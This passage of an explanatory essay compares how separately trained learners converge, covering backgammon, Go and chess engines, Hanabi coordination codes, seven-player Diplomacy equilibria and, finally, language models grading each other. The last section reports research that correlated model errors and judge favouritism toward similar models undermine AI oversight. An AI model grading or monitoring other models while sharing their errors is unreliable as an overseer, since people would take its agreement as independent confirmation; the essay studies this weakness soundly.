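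### Shared methods and borrowed knowledge

TD-Gammon weakens the idea that people and programs agree only because the programs were given human knowledge. Its stronger versions used expert-designed inputs but still rejected the experts' opening. In Go and chess, DeepMind trained programs without human games, and many of the standard openings appeared anyway.

Knowledge has also flowed from engines to humans. Keith's survey covers games played after Robertie's article, so its 60% figure for the split with 2-1 doesn't independently support TD-Gammon. For the same reason, 3-3 invasions by Go professionals in 2019 don't independently support the Go engines. Stockfish's agreement with Leela isn't independent either, because Stockfish has used Leela's evaluations.

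Learning by self-play explains some of the agreement between engines, particularly on mistakes such as the ring error in Go, but less of their agreement with people. Players before 2016 valued a rook at about five pawns, as AlphaZero does, without having learned from millions of games against themselves.

A program can discover good openings without search, at least in a game with dice, though search greatly improves play in Go. The rules and self-play explain many of the openings that engines and humans share, but both explanations rely on one player's gain being the other's loss.

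### Hanabi: a good code that nobody else knows

Two chess programs can settle on different sound moves without harm, because a strategy that guarantees at least a draw does so against every opponent, including one that trained on another opening. In a cooperative game, however, a move may be good only if the partner understands it.

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints to point out cards of one colour or rank, and try to play five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Two players might also agree on extra meanings for hints, for instance that a hint about red means "discard your oldest card".

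In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve networks with each of several methods, using three seeds for each of four network designs. They then paired networks that had not trained together.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
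| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Every method achieves excellent scores when the partners trained together, but plain self-play scores drop sharply with unfamiliar partners. In one pair, a network hints at a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner takes the hint as an instruction to play the second.

Other-play removes some of these private codes. During training, it swaps the colours at random for each player, so a code that depends on one particular colour stops working. Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play partners can settle on any of the nine, but strangers choosing among them at random match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.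 Strangers can earn 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both identify.

In card prediction, the learner also predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. The rules and the cards determine the right answer, whatever code the partners use. Adding this task raised the learner's score with partners it had not trained with from 2.52 to 17.65, which suggests that outside feedback can lead separate learners to agree even when self-play leaves them free to differ.

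The collapse also depends on how different the learners are. Another self-play program, which Hu and colleagues used in their test with people, scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, and its codes were consistent across runs. But twenty members of a board game club averaged 9.15 points with it, compared with 15.75 with the best other-play program. So separate runs of one method can agree on a convention that isn't natural to anyone else.

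*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) still describes playing with unfamiliar partners as a challenge for self-play programs in Hanabi.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy lets us keep almost the same rules and training method while changing the number of players. Each player commands armies and fleets, and all players write their orders at the same time. A unit can support another unit's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Players cannot talk in the version used in these experiments, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

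In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA without human games. It looks one turn ahead, using one network to suggest orders and another to evaluate the resulting positions. A turn can have more than $10^{20}$ possible actions, so DORA also takes promising sets of orders and changes them in one area of the map to find actions the first network would miss.

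In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% in 26 games against leading human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But a program trained to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their games, much as the ring attacker beat KataGo.

With seven players, the results depend heavily on who the other six are. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. If all played equally well, the single copy would score 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, and one version of DORA's method both started from human games.

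| Single program | Six opponents | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started version | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started version | 0.5% |
| Human-started version | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started version | 2.2% |

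Even a second run of DORA does badly among copies of the first, and the first does badly among copies of the second, so a difference in strength can't explain the result. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs settled on different equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone. For example, if six players expect and support one attack, a seventh who prefers an equally good attack gets no help.

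DORA had some success against human-like players despite missing human conventions. It scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates human games, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a later remedy, which penalises the search for moving too far from a policy that imitates people. The resulting program predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and played much better.

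The two-player result shows that DORA's method can handle Diplomacy's map and orders, although the smaller game is also easier in other ways. With seven players, good results in self-play no longer imply good results against other opponents, because the rules determine who wins but not which conventions the other players follow.

### Concepts in the domain or habits of the method

There are two broader, competing explanations for why separate learners become alike. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI researcher John Wentworth has developed, is that the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful to very different learners, because a few summaries carry most of the information that matters at a distance. The Platonic representation hypothesis, from work by Minyoung Huh and others, is that neural networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more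 capable, even if some train on images and others on text, because the same reality produces both.

The opposing view is that networks trained in similar ways develop similar representations and make similar errors. Two networks might resemble each other because both learned by small adjustments to their weights, from overlapping data and with the same objective. We could then infer little from their resemblance about what a different kind of learner would find.

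AlphaZero learned the concepts of material and king safety without human examples, and a player who ignores them loses. Tesauro similarly found patterns in the weights of his backgammon program, TD-Gammon, that roughly matched features an expert might design. These concepts seem to come from the games themselves, and people found them by other means.

The order of learning is harder to interpret. TD-Gammon first learned rules like "blots are bad", which a simple weighted sum of the board can express, and only later learned that the value of a point depends on the rest of the position. AlphaZero began with material, which is also a weighted sum. Both games reward such rules, which supports the domain explanation. But Tesauro also notes that networks trained by this general method often learn the linear part of a problem first, which supports the other explanation. Nim shows that a concept's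 presence in the domain is not enough for a network to learn it. The rule there is exactly right and always useful, but no weighted sum of the heap sizes expresses it, and it was not learned.

Shared mistakes are a better test of the method than shared successes. Two competent learners can reach the same correct answer for unrelated reasons, but if they make the same unusual mistake, a common cause is more likely. The ring error fits this well, since engines share it and people don't. The test isn't perfect, because very different players can make the same mistake in a misleading position. For example, several groups of human solvers missed the same cut on the 7 × 7 board.

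The two explanations are compatible if each accounts for a different part of the evidence. To test them separately, researchers would need equally capable learners that had learned in very different ways. These learners should still share the useful concepts if the domain explanation is right, and make different errors if the method explanation is right. The closest comparison is between people and engines, which agree on piece values and differ on rings, as predicted, but people are much weaker players.

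### When language models check each other

A language model learns mainly by predicting human text, so it starts with the human influence that DeepMind removed from AlphaZero. As models take on questions whose answers people can't easily check, developers increasingly use other models to grade those answers or supply training data. If several models agree on an answer, people may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

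As with chess and Go engines, agreement is worth less if the models make the same mistakes. For two models answering yes-or-no questions, each with error rate $e$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P = e^2 + k\,e(1-e)$$

where $k$ measures how far their errors coincide. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The table applies this to made-up error rates.

| Accuracy of each model | $k$ | Both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
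|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 95% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.8% |

In the table, the models with 95% accuracy and $k = 0.5$ are wrong on 2.8% of the answers they agree on, compared with 1.2% for the models with 90% accuracy and independent errors. Agreement between better models can therefore be less reliable, but only if their errors coincide much more. This makes it important in practice to know whether errors become more alike as models improve.

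Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a statistic that extends $k$ to multiple-choice questions:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance we would expect for independent models of the same accuracy. Without this correction, two good models would look alike because both are usually right. Unlike $k$, the statistic also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

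Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. On both of the large question sets, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Convergence on the truth alone doesn't explain this, because the similarity measure adjusts for how often the models are right.

Goel and colleagues looked for a cause but did not establish one. Models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little. The trend was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the training method contributes. Goel and colleagues also found that changing the network design may not be enough to make errors more varied, much as switching to a transformer did not remove the ring error in Go.

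Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the trend. When two good models give the correct answer but the key is wrong, the statistic counts a shared mistake. As models improve, these errors cause a larger share of their apparent mistakes. The same problem arose when grandmasters lost points for sound moves that differed from AlphaZero's.

Similarity also affects the grades that models give. In another experiment, nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model of its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama scored 51%. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that judges gave higher grades to models whose errors resembled their own, with correlations between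 0.35 and 0.65 across the judges. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't ensure an independent opinion.

When a larger model was trained on a smaller model's answers, it tended to improve more if the two had made different mistakes beforehand. The larger models averaged 75.1% before this training and 82.5% after it, compared with 79.2% for the smaller models. Goel and colleagues call for ways to make models less alike without making them worse, because only an experiment that does this could show that similarity causes these effects.

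It is unclear whether language models would share fewer errors if they were trained on checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. This training resembles learning from the outcome of a game. Experience with games suggests that it would correct many of the errors that models now share from human text, but it might also give them new shared errors, as self-play did with rings of stones in Go. The main analysis by Goel and colleagues does not separate models trained this way from the rest, and the models it covers date from early 2025 or before.

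When no person can verify an answer, the number of models that agree on it is therefore weak evidence by itself. Researchers can estimate $k$ on questions with known answers, as Haque and colleagues used tablebases to test Leela, but the estimate may be too low for unfamiliar questions. A stronger check would be to search deliberately for questions on which the models agree and are wrong, as with KataGo's rings, and to include checkers that learned in other ways. Where an answer depends on convention, as in Hanabi, even perfect agreement may show only that the models learned the same convention.
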